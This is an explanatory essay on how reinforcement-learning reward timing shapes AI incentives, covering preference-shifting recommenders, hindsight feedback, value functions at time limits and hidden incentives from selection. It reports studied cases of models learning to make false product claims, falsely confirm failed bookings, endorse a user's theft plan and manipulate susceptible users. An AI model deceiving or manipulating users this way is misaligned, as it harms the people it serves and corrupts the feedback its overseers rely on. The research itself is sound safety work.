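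Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic recommender, rewarded only for immediate engagement, with one trained by reinforcement learning on engagement over the whole interaction. They scored the items users chose separately by the users' preferences at the time, by their original preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if the recommender had shown them random items.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences after random items |
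|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by moving nearly everyone to the same part of the circle. Judged by users' original preferences, what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender also pushed users in that direction, but less strongly, even though it had no incentive to do so. It offered what got engagement at each step, and users' preferences shifted in response.

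For the third recommender, Carroll and colleagues added the other two scores to the reward. It got 30% less engagement than the long-term recommender but kept preferences much closer to where they would otherwise have been. In a real app nobody can observe users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices and predict how they would change. A recommender trained using this model, with the same two scores added to its reward, did almost as well.

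The simulation shows that long-term reward can produce such shifts, but it provides little evidence of how common they are. Carroll and colleagues deliberately created an environment in which changing users' preferences increased reward, with a single dimension of taste and only six kinds of selection available to the recommender. They note that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind real recommenders have. Their penalty also has a drawback. It applies to any unfamiliar change in preferences, so someone who discovers a love of opera through a recommender would look much like someone who has been manipulated.

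A one-step learner might not prevent these shifts. The myopic recommender in the simulation earned reward only for immediate engagement, whereas Spotify's bandit earns reward for 59 days of listening. If a recommended true-crime podcast gives a user a taste for the genre, and the user therefore keeps listening to it for weeks, all of those days count towards the reward for that one recommendation. The bandit has no later decisions to prepare for, but it can still score higher by choosing shows that change users' tastes.

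## Advice rated after its consequences are known: hindsight feedback

A return visit doesn't show whether the service did the user any good. Developers can also ask users for a rating, usually straight away, with a thumbs-up button under the chatbot's reply. Users who click it before acting on the advice can only rate how good the advice sounds. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings, and if the ratings come too early, it rewards confident or flattering claims that users can't yet check. Hindsight feedback means asking for the rating once users know how the advice turned out.

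### A shopping assistant that knows more than its customer

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of this idea in *RLHS*. A customer who wants, for example, a TV with 8K resolution asks a shop's chatbot about three models. The chatbot has a table of prices and features, with some entries unspecified, but the customer can't see any of the features. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the three TVs or nothing.

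In training, a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It visited two shops and chose the one that had served it better. Liang and colleagues varied what it knew at that point:

- **Immediate feedback:** only the conversations
- **Partial hindsight:** also whether the product it had bought met its requirement
- **Oracle hindsight:** the full information about the outcome

All the outcomes were simulated, so no model learned from what happened to a real customer. The chatbots were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, trained on 10,000 comparisons. Liang and colleagues used two training methods: PPO, which rewards the model's own new answers, and DPO, which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

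They measured the customer's satisfaction and, separately, the real benefit. A customer who buys nothing gets a benefit of 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature gets −1. Otherwise the benefit is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when a suitable TV cost $1,000 gives 0.8. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

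| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A purchase scores below 0 only if the product lacks the required feature, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought the wrong product. Customers still gave the chatbot nearly the highest possible rating. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered real benefit when Llama-3-8B recommended restaurants and online courses.

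The same group examined the false claims more closely in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). When the table didn't specify the feature the customer wanted, the original model claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases, and the model trained on immediate feedback did so in 84.5%. When the table showed that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9% after training. The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities of the answers to estimate the models' beliefs. These estimates changed much less than the claims did, so training seems mainly to have made what the model told customers depend less on what it believed.

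### The test with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and assigned half to each version of Llama-3-8B. Participants received a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot, chose what, if anything, to buy, and rated the service. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
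|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots differ clearly in the second ratings but barely in the first, so a developer who relied on the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

The study provides less evidence about the effect of waiting. Participants typically finished in under five minutes, spent no money of their own, and got a reliable answer about the product from the experimenters. The two ratings differed in what participants knew about the product, although an early workshop version of *RLHS* credited the improvement to "simply delaying human feedback". A customer who waited a month without learning the TV's resolution might give the same rating as on the first day.

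### Why the outcome removes a reason to mislead

The theoretical argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let *z* be the customer's state of mind afterwards, *s* the facts about the products, and *U*(*s*, *z*) the benefit the customer can expect if the facts are *s* and they act as *z* leads them to. In slightly simplified notation, the two values are

$$V_{\text{before}} = E_{s \sim b(z)}[\,U(s,z)\,] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{after}} = E_{s \sim w}[\,U(s,z)\,]$$

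*b*(*z*) stands for the customer's beliefs about the facts, and *w* for a source that the conversation didn't influence, such as a simulation run without access to the chat. The chatbot's words affect *z*. In the first formula, *z* influences both what the customer buys and how good the purchase seems, but in the second it influences only what the customer buys.

Suppose a $1,000 TV has a 30% chance of supporting 8K, and a $1,400 TV certainly supports it. The customer buys the cheaper TV if the chatbot claims that both support 8K, but buys the more expensive one if the chatbot admits that it doesn't know whether the cheaper one does.

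| Chatbot's answer | Benefit the customer expects | Actual average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| "Both support 8K" | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| "I'm only sure about the $1,400 one" | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Immediate feedback favours the false claim and hindsight favours the honest answer.

Liang and colleagues point out that a simulated outcome doesn't have to be accurate for hindsight feedback to work, since the chatbot can't change the simulation's errors by misleading the customer. When the small chatbot's own model replaced the 70-billion-parameter model as the simulator, the average benefit after PPO training was still 0.12. But the chatbot could still exploit fixed errors. If the simulation overrated one brand, training would favour steering customers towards that brand, much as a recommender can exploit errors in a predictor of long-term engagement.

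A theorem in the paper also covers consequences that unfold over time. If the person giving feedback has seen *N* steps of consequences, the part they have missed can change the total by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor and the rewards lie between *r*ₘᵢₙ and *r*ₘₐₓ. The limit shrinks as *N* grows, but perhaps slowly. With daily steps and γ at 0.99, a rating after 30 days could still miss up to 73% of the possible range, and one after 300 days about 5%. The theorem assumes that people judge what they have observed correctly, apart from some random error, so it doesn't cover a customer who misinterprets a bad result.

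### Manipulation learned from immediate ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how strongly immediate feedback can change a model's behavior. Other language models played the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and rated each of its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained Llama on both groups, and repeated the process.

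The experiments used four settings, in which users booked tickets, talked to a therapist-like chatbot, asked whether to try something risky, or discussed politics. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wrote that she was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell, and the trained model called her plan clever.

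These users were designed to reward bad advice, which is unrealistic for most people. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users giving such ratings. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users but continued to advise the others properly.

Encouraging only the susceptible users can raise the average rating, as an example with invented ratings shows. Suppose most users rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 2, while the susceptible 2% rate sound advice 4 and encouragement 9. The average rating is 7.92 if everyone gets sound advice and 2.14 if everyone gets encouragement. If only the susceptible users get encouragement and the rest get sound advice, the average is 8.02. The developer would see a rise of a tenth of a point over giving everyone sound advice.

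In the main experiment, the profiles of susceptible users described them as gullible or dependent. In another version, both groups of users started with identical descriptions, and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

Two safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful stopped the booking assistant from claiming success, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

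The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they didn't test them with real users. They also tried training over up to 10 conversation steps and saw no clear increase in harm compared with one or two. Training was unstable at that length, so the result is weak evidence on whether longer horizons make manipulation worse.

### Later evidence from real conversations

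In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to find real users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. Severe potential for belief distortion was rare, appearing in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

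This supports the 2024 experiment's premise that some users reward harmful replies, but it doesn't show that training on their ratings made Claude worse. Preference models score replies during training, and the researchers also tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the reply it scored highest out of up to 32 barely changed the share of harmful replies. A reward that combines several aims may therefore be less dangerous than thumbs up alone.

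Researchers also disagree about how much flattery comes from feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that models often agree with users more after training on preferences. OpenAI blamed a flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025 on too much weight given to short-term feedback. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models already flatter users before preference training, along with a failed attempt to reproduce that finding on OpenAI's models. Hindsight feedback would address only the flattery that ratings cause.

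### When the truth doesn't reach the rating

Customers often learn only about the option they chose. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight recommended a $950 model as the only suitable choice, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer would find that the racks adjusted and have no reason to complain. Oracle hindsight, which real customers rarely get, would reveal the cheaper model.

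People who don't buy learn even less. In the study with human participants, they received no new information before their second rating, so they couldn't discover that the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. The booking assistant's false confirmation could also go unnoticed. A traveller who goes to the airport finds out, but one who cancelled the trip because of the weather may never learn that the booking tool had failed.

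Other users see the consequences and still believe the advice. Sharma and colleagues found people who had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators after Claude endorsed their suspicions, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were still rated above average, while those in which users had acted against their own values were rated much lower. The lower ratings partly reflect how the researchers identified such actions, since expressions of regret were one of the signs they used. Still, the contrast suggests that a later rating works best when the user can recognize the mistake, and a persuasive chatbot can make that less likely.

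A rating can also come after the first consequences but before the important ones. In Williams and colleagues' risky-advice setting, a user who tried the harmful activity had a good experience and gave higher ratings in the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the dangers so that more users would try it. Waiting slightly longer made the feedback worse here, because the ratings reflected the user's enjoyment but not the later harm.

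### What a later rating changes

Hindsight changes which facts the rating reflects. It doesn't by itself make more of the chatbot's decisions share the reward:

| When the customer rates the chatbot | Facts the rating can reflect | Chatbot's decisions that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the advice | How good the advice sounds | The advice |
| After a simulated purchase | The simulated result | The advice |
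| After 30 days, with no further contact | A month of use | The advice |
| After 30 days, with weekly messages that share the reward | A month of use | The advice and the messages |

A real rating on day 30 extends the incentivized episode to 30 days, while a simulated purchase does not. With the real rating, the chatbot's reward also depends on what the customer comes to think of the product and whether they answer the survey.

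This gives the chatbot a reason to influence the later rating, even if it speaks to the customer only once. It could recommend products whose faults are hard to notice, or tell the customer that a poor picture will improve with use. Weekly messages would give it more chances to influence the rating, for example by blaming the manufacturer for a fault or reassuring the customer just before the survey. They would also give it a reason to keep its access to the customer.

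Developers could limit this by having someone who never saw the conversation check whether the TV supports 8K. That person's answer wouldn't depend on how persuasive the chatbot had been. This works for product specifications, but only the user can judge whether relationship advice was good, and the chatbot may have influenced that judgement.

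## What a value function learns at a time limit

A late result can count in training even if nobody waits for it and no separate model predicts it. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train their own predictor, the value function, which estimates the total reward the agent can still expect from its current state. If a timer stops a training run, the algorithm can use this estimate in place of the rewards that would have come later. An agent trained on runs of a second or two can then learn to act for rewards that come after the timer. Whether it does depends on how the algorithm treats the timer. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) examines this choice.

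### The bootstrapped update

REINFORCE uses the full return, so it has to wait for the last reward of the episode. With a value function, an algorithm can update after a single step. Suppose the agent takes an action in state *s*, receives reward *r* and reaches state *s*′. The algorithm computes a target,

$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s')$$

where *v̂* is the current estimate of the value function, and moves *v̂*(*s*) part of the way towards *y*. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the algorithm corrects one estimate partly with another.

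If *v̂*(*s*) is 5, the action earns 1, *v̂*(*s*′) is 6 and γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The action turned out 1.4 better than expected, so the update makes it more probable and raises the estimate for *s*. The next time the agent reaches *s* from an earlier state, the earlier state's estimate rises too, so a late reward gradually raises the estimates for the states that lead to it.

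### Two rules for the timer

Developers often stop runs early so that the agent can practise from many different starting points. When time runs out, the algorithm can treat the stop as the end of the task and count all later reward as zero, which makes the target *r*. Alternatively, it can treat the stop as an interruption and keep its estimate of later reward, which makes the target *r* + γ*v̂*(*s*′).

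Suppose a coding agent gets forty steps per run. At step 40 it can tidy up a set of tests, which costs 1 now and would bring in 3 at step 41. With γ at 0.9, and a value function that has correctly learned what the tidy state is worth, the two rules give opposite answers:

| Treatment of the timer | Calculation | Score for tidying |
|---|---|---|
| End of the task | −1 | −1 |
| Interruption | −1 + 0.9 × 3 | +1.7 |

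If doing nothing scores 0, training discourages tidying under the first rule and encourages it under the second. The second rule would still favour tidying if the reward of 3 came ten steps after the action, when it would be worth about 1.05, but not if it came eleven steps after, when it would be worth 0.94. With γ at 0.99, the longest delay that would still favour tidying would be 109 steps.

The first rule is correct if the task ends when the timer runs out. Pardo and colleagues recommend then telling the agent how much time is left. Otherwise the same state leads to different amounts of reward depending on the time left, and the estimate settles on an inaccurate average. A developer may also choose the first rule to keep later reward out of training, as in a method called MONA.

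Both rules count later reward as zero after a real ending, such as a robot's fall. Under the second rule, a robot that expects further reward loses that reward if it falls, but not if it runs out of time. Similarly, a deployed agent would lose all the reward it expected after shutdown if its developer recorded shutdown as a real ending. If the developer recorded it as an interruption, the target would still include that reward.

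### Learning beyond the end of a run

In one of the experiments by Pardo and colleagues, an agent moves around a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move costs 1, and a run lasts at most three steps. The researchers trained three versions:

| Version | What it learned |
|---|---|
| Timer counts as the end, agent doesn't know the time left | Heads for the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it |
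| Timer counts as the end, agent knows the time left | Heads for the nearest goal if it can get there, otherwise stays put |
| Timer counts as an interruption | Heads for the goal worth 50 |

The third version learned routes longer than any training run could cover by combining what it learned from short runs. Runs began at random places, so some began next to the large goal, and from these the algorithm learned a value of 49 for that square. When other runs passed through the square or timed out there, the algorithm used the 49 to compute the target for the square before it. With γ at 0.99, a square two moves from the goal is worth −1 + 0.99 × 49, or 47.5, and one four moves away is worth 44.6.

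A simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, showed the same effect on a larger scale. Pardo and colleagues trained it with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that trains a value function, or critic, alongside the policy. When they treated the timer as an interruption, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time, from training runs of only 200 steps, or about a second and a half.

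When the time limit counted as the end of the task and the robot received the remaining time as input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end of a 300-step run. This added some distance, and the fall carried no penalty because the run was over. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish".

In another experiment, a ball was trained to push a cube to one target after another. Training runs lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, while test runs lasted 1,000. The version that treated the timer as an interruption reached far more targets than standard PPO. The paper plots these results and doesn't give exact scores, but each PPO experiment used ten random seeds, and the advantage appeared in all three tasks without a natural time limit.

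### How far the estimate reaches

The robot hopped for two hours, but it was trained with γ at 0.99, which gave it an effective horizon of 100 steps, or less than a second. This short horizon was enough to keep it going because hopping well over the next second leaves the robot in a position to hop well for the second after that. A long-running agent may likewise have a short motivational horizon.

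The value function also needs data about what happens after the time limit. A hopping robot has much the same posture and speed at step 200 as at step 50, so earlier parts of other runs show how much reward it can still get. The grid agent needed runs that started near the goal. Pardo and colleagues warn that the method depends on reliable predictions, and suggest varying the starting points if short runs can't explore everything.

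The failed patch is a harder case. If every run takes place in a test environment and ends after ten minutes, no run contains a production failure. The value function then can't learn that some patches fail after three weeks, even if γ is 1 and the algorithm treats every time limit as an interruption. It could learn this from other runs that start with a patch already in production and include the later failures, but the algorithm would need to recognise which states at the end of the ten-minute runs resemble those starting points.

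Carlsmith doesn't count predicted consequences, so by his definition the Hopper's incentivized episode still ends at the timer. The length of the episode is therefore a poor guide to the behaviour that training favours when the update includes a learned value. Spotify's outcome predictor has a similar effect, but a value function is trained while the agent acts, and partly on its own estimates.

### Moving a late reward to its cause

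Bootstrapping passes a late reward back slowly. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of updates needed to correct the value estimates can grow exponentially with the delay. They instead redistribute the reward by training a network to predict an episode's total reward after every step, then giving each step a reward equal to the change it caused in the prediction.

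For the patch that fails after three weeks, the calculation might look like this:

| Event | Predicted total after it | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the error report | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Agent changes a file that other programs share | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Agent runs only the quickest test | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Agent submits the patch | −0.8 | 0 |
| Patch fails in production | −1 (actual) | −0.2 |

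The redistributed rewards add up to −1, the same as the original penalty. The last entry corrects the prediction error. Because every episode keeps its original total, each policy's average score is unchanged and the best policy stays the same.

This guarantee applies to learning without discounting, in episodes that have a limited length or reach a final state. With discounting, moving a reward can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 in twenty steps. With γ at 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.36 now, so the agent should take the 1. If redistribution moved the 3 to the moment of choice, the agent should take the 3.

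If the reward redistribution is perfect for the current policy, the expected future reward after every step is zero. A learner can then compare actions by their immediate reward alone. The algorithm redoes the redistribution as the policy changes. Such a learner would be myopic in the technical sense, but its training would favour the same actions as training on the late outcome. So a short gap between action and reward in a training log is not evidence that the reward concerns only short-term results.

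The theorem covers which policy scores best, not what motivation a model acquires. A reward of −0.4 for changing a shared file might teach the agent to avoid shared files without teaching it to care about production failures. A single penalty at the end reinforces that habit less directly. Redistributing the reward could therefore leave the incentive unchanged but still affect which of several equally successful motivations the agent develops.

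Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on small artificial tasks. In one, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. The right pair gives a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately and nothing later. Redistribution moves the 150 back to the first two moves, so their combined reward becomes 100. RUDDER learned this task, and two others with delayed rewards, much faster than the methods it was compared with.

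The results on 52 Atari video games were less decisive. RUDDER learned faster than standard PPO on 32 games and slower on 20. Its final scores were higher on 29 games and lower on 23, a difference that could easily be chance. The gains were larger on four games that the researchers chose for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where RUDDER moved reward to the actions that steered the ball. The researchers acknowledge that the network has trouble with very long sequences and can produce spurious rewards.

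RUDDER also has to wait for the real outcome, because its network learns from completed episodes and its final correction uses that outcome. A developer could leave out the correction and update the agent immediately, but the reward would then be an outcome predictor's score, with errors the agent could exploit. Unlike bootstrapping, redistribution can't account for anything after the episode ends, because it only divides up the reward within the episode.

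### Language models with and without critics

Recent training of language-model agents has mostly used no value function. GRPO uses only the final scores of whole attempts, so nothing that happens after an attempt ends affects the calculation unless the score measures something later. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as the dominant algorithms for training agents. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely gave up critics, which are learned value functions, after GRPO succeeded in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Critics take extra memory, complicate the software and can give unreliable estimates.

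Some developers of agents for long tasks still use critics or have returned to them. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces, trained with PPO and a pretrained critic. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent trained with a form of PPO whose critic gets information the agent doesn't have. *Turn-PPO* (2025) estimates the value of whole turns in a conversation, and *VETTA* (2026) estimates the value of both turns and single tokens.

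*T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work in a computer terminal, gives a practical reason for using a critic instead of GRPO. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so the agent learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. A critic can evaluate a single attempt, so the same budget covers more tasks. In a trial run with GRPO, the agent solved 46 of 89 test tasks after both ten and twenty updates. But two checkpoints from one run are weak evidence against GRPO.

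*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) found the opposite pattern. PPO beat GRPO on the shortest tasks, 90.6% to 85.4%, but was ineffective on the longest because its critic couldn't learn reliably from a single reward at the end. Differences in critic quality may explain part of the disagreement. In *VAPO* (2025), a set of improvements to PPO raised a model's math score from 5 to 60, but the score was only 11 when the critic wasn't trained in advance.

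The number of attempts per update matters too. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with few attempts per update, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. For terminal agents, PPO still led at 512 attempts, and the methods tied at 2,048. The researchers ran each terminal setting only once, but the pattern also appeared in their simpler tasks, which they repeated several times.

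None of this extends the agent's horizon past the end of a run. Wei and colleagues set the value of the final state to zero, as in the first rule for timers. They also train their critics on the full rewards observed in each run, so the targets never include reward from later runs. Within a run, the discount factor rarely shortens the horizon. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) notes that developers commonly set γ to 1 so that training doesn't penalise long answers.

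The second rule does appear within single answers. In ByteDance Seed's *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), a model can write up to 24,000 tokens (pieces of words), but it pauses every 8,000 tokens for a policy update before continuing the same answer. At each pause, the algorithm assumes that the next token would leave the value unchanged, and uses the critic's estimate in place of the unwritten part. The first 8,000 tokens can therefore earn credit for a correct result that the model has yet to write. The critic learns only from finished answers, so its own training targets contain no estimates. The method matched ordinary PPO on a mathematics test in 60% less time.

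The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an effect of the first rule. At the start of training, a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off roughly 40% of one model's answers. These answers all scored 0, including any that would have been correct with a few hundred more tokens. The developers tried excluding them from the update because the penalty could bias training.

Reward redistribution is still a specialist method. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists several successors to RUDDER, the simplest of which divides the total reward equally among all steps. *AgentOPSD* (2026) points out that RUDDER and similar methods bring back overhead that GRPO had removed, such as training an extra model. Its own method gets a signal for each turn from one extra pass through a teacher model.

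### Rewards that cross sessions

Some methods do pass reward between what their developers call episodes. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), an agent attempts the same task several times in a row and can use what happened in earlier attempts. The results of later attempts count towards earlier actions, so the agent can earn reward for finding out something useful on its first attempt. *MAGE* (2026) rewards each attempt for its improvement over the one before, and earlier actions also get credit for later improvements. Both methods add up rewards the agent received and don't estimate the value of anything after the last attempt, so the whole series is one incentivized episode in Carlsmith's sense.

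Agents that keep a memory between conversations are closer to ordinary use. *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026) trains such agents with "Cross-Session Truth Rewards". The reward itself spans more than one session, so the training doesn't need a value function to extend beyond a single session.

None of the language-model methods described here is reported to learn a value estimate that carries over from one user session to the next. Kuaishou's recommender does, because its value function includes the gaps before future visits. Agents that learn without episodes also have such estimates. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) describes a small simulated agent that never resets and is judged by its average reward over unlimited time. The paper treats γ as a setting of the agent that controls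 how far ahead it plans, separate from the objective.

A developer could build the same thing for a coding agent by treating the end of each session as an interruption. The training data would have to link each session to later ones on the same codebase, and if sessions could continue indefinitely, γ would have to be below 1 to keep the total reward finite. Suppose the reward from later sessions totals 8 when the agent leaves the code tidy and 6 when it doesn't. With a discount of 0.9 between sessions, tidying would add 1.8 to the current session's score, which would outweigh a loss of 1 in immediate reward. Leaving the user more dependent on the agent would also add 1.8 if it raised later reward from 6 to 8.

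## Selection between model versions: hidden incentives for distributional shift

A developer who links sessions through a value function has chosen to reward later effects. A developer can also reward them without choosing to, by training several versions of a model on immediate reward and keeping the ones that score best. A version that did something last week to make this week's work easier will score higher this week, so the developer may keep it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small experiments to find out when this happens.

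### Incentives that are present but hidden

Distributional shift is a change over time in the data a system receives. For example, a crash predictor trained in summer has to make predictions for snowy roads in winter. Krueger and colleagues call the shift auto-induced if the system's own outputs cause it. A news site's recommender that promotes inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers and keep those whose clicks are easy to predict. The recommender then becomes more accurate, even though it is no better at predicting what the original readers would click. Auto-induced shift can also be the purpose of a system. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, which prevents the crashes it predicts.

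An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is hidden from a learner if the learner wouldn't pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. For example, a model could raise its test score by memorizing the test answers, so the incentive to memorize them is present, but developers hide it by keeping the test out of the training data. An incentive that isn't hidden is revealed, though a learner may still fail to act on it because the task is too hard or there is too little data. Whether an incentive is hidden depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward, so a developer can reveal one by changing only the algorithm.

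Carroll and colleagues penalized changes in users' tastes. If the incentive to cause such changes is hidden instead, the learner has no reason either to cause them or to prevent them. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive, because people's preferences also change in response to good arguments. But harmful shifts can still happen by accident, as they did with Carroll and colleagues' myopic recommender.

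### A game against the agent's own last move

The main experiment adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here there is one agent, and its opponent is its own previous action. The rewards are:

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

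Defecting instead of cooperating raises the agent's reward by 1/2 at the current step (the difference within each row) but lowers it by 1 at the next step (the difference within each column). An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0.

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. With a discount factor of γ, that later gain is worth γ now, so cooperating is better if γ is above 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore always defect. Krueger and colleagues count defection as passing the test. Cooperation in this game represents acting now to change later conditions, and a designer who makes a learner myopic wants it to have no incentive to do that.

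The basic learner observes nothing and consists of a single number, which sets its probability of defecting. It updates that number by REINFORCE with γ = 0. The previous action is already fixed by the time of each update, so defecting always scores 1/2 more than cooperating. Training therefore pushes towards defection. As expected, these learners almost never ended up cooperating.

### How copying reveals the incentive

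Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a slower selection process around the ordinary training. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, the algorithm ranked the learners by their reward at the last step and replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters. It also randomly changed settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's own updates still used γ = 0.

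With this outer loop, many populations learned to cooperate. A learner that has cooperated throughout an interval gets 0 on the last step, while one that has defected throughout gets −1/2, so the cooperator is more likely to be copied. Cooperation was more common with larger populations, which ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners, and with shorter intervals. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy such a learner.

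Cooperation also appeared when the interval was only one step, although the ranking then covered a single reward. The likely reason is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, and therefore starts from a better position. Suppose five learners all cooperate until one of them, A, switches to defection. After every step, the best learner replaces the worst:

| Step | A's reward | B's reward | Reward of the other three | What the outer loop does |
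|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | Copies A over B, so B will defect |
| 2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Copies B over A, which changes nothing |
| 3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over A or B |

Defection spreads at first, but each defector's previous defections then lower its own reward, so both fall behind the cooperators. If no other agent switches, all five are cooperating again a few steps later.

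To check that the effect wasn't specific to population-based training, Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE as the outer loop to maximize total reward over the interval. This also produced cooperation, but only if the interval was longer than one step.

A similar effect appeared in a prediction task. The learner had to guess two random numbers that averaged zero, so its best guess for each was 0. But guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict at the next step. Such a guess added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step. Ordinary training kept the guess near zero, while population-based training with large populations often led the learner to guess above 0.5 and accept the larger error to reduce the next one.

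The cooperating agents could not have been planning ahead, because each was a single number with no information about the game. They behaved as if they cared about the next step only because the outer loop had kept the versions that did well on that step. Selection on later results can therefore produce far-sighted behaviour in agents that have no goals about the future.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

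A Q-learning agent sometimes cooperated without any outer loop. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in their main results, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The agent estimated the value of each action and picked the action with the higher estimate, except on a tenth of its moves, which it chose at random. With γ at 0, each estimate was just the average reward that had followed that action.

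If each action were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that usually repeats its previous action mostly sees defections that follow defections, which earn −1/2, and cooperation that follows cooperation, which earns 0. Cooperation can then look at least as good as defection in the agent's averages, even though defecting would earn more at every step. The error resembles the one in the surrogate index, where people's free time made early activity look more valuable than it was.

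The way the estimates change also keeps the agent cooperating. While it mostly cooperates, an occasional random defection earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher, the agent starts to defect, gets −1/2 from the second defection on, and soon switches back to cooperating. In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07. In the other runs, the estimates settled at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

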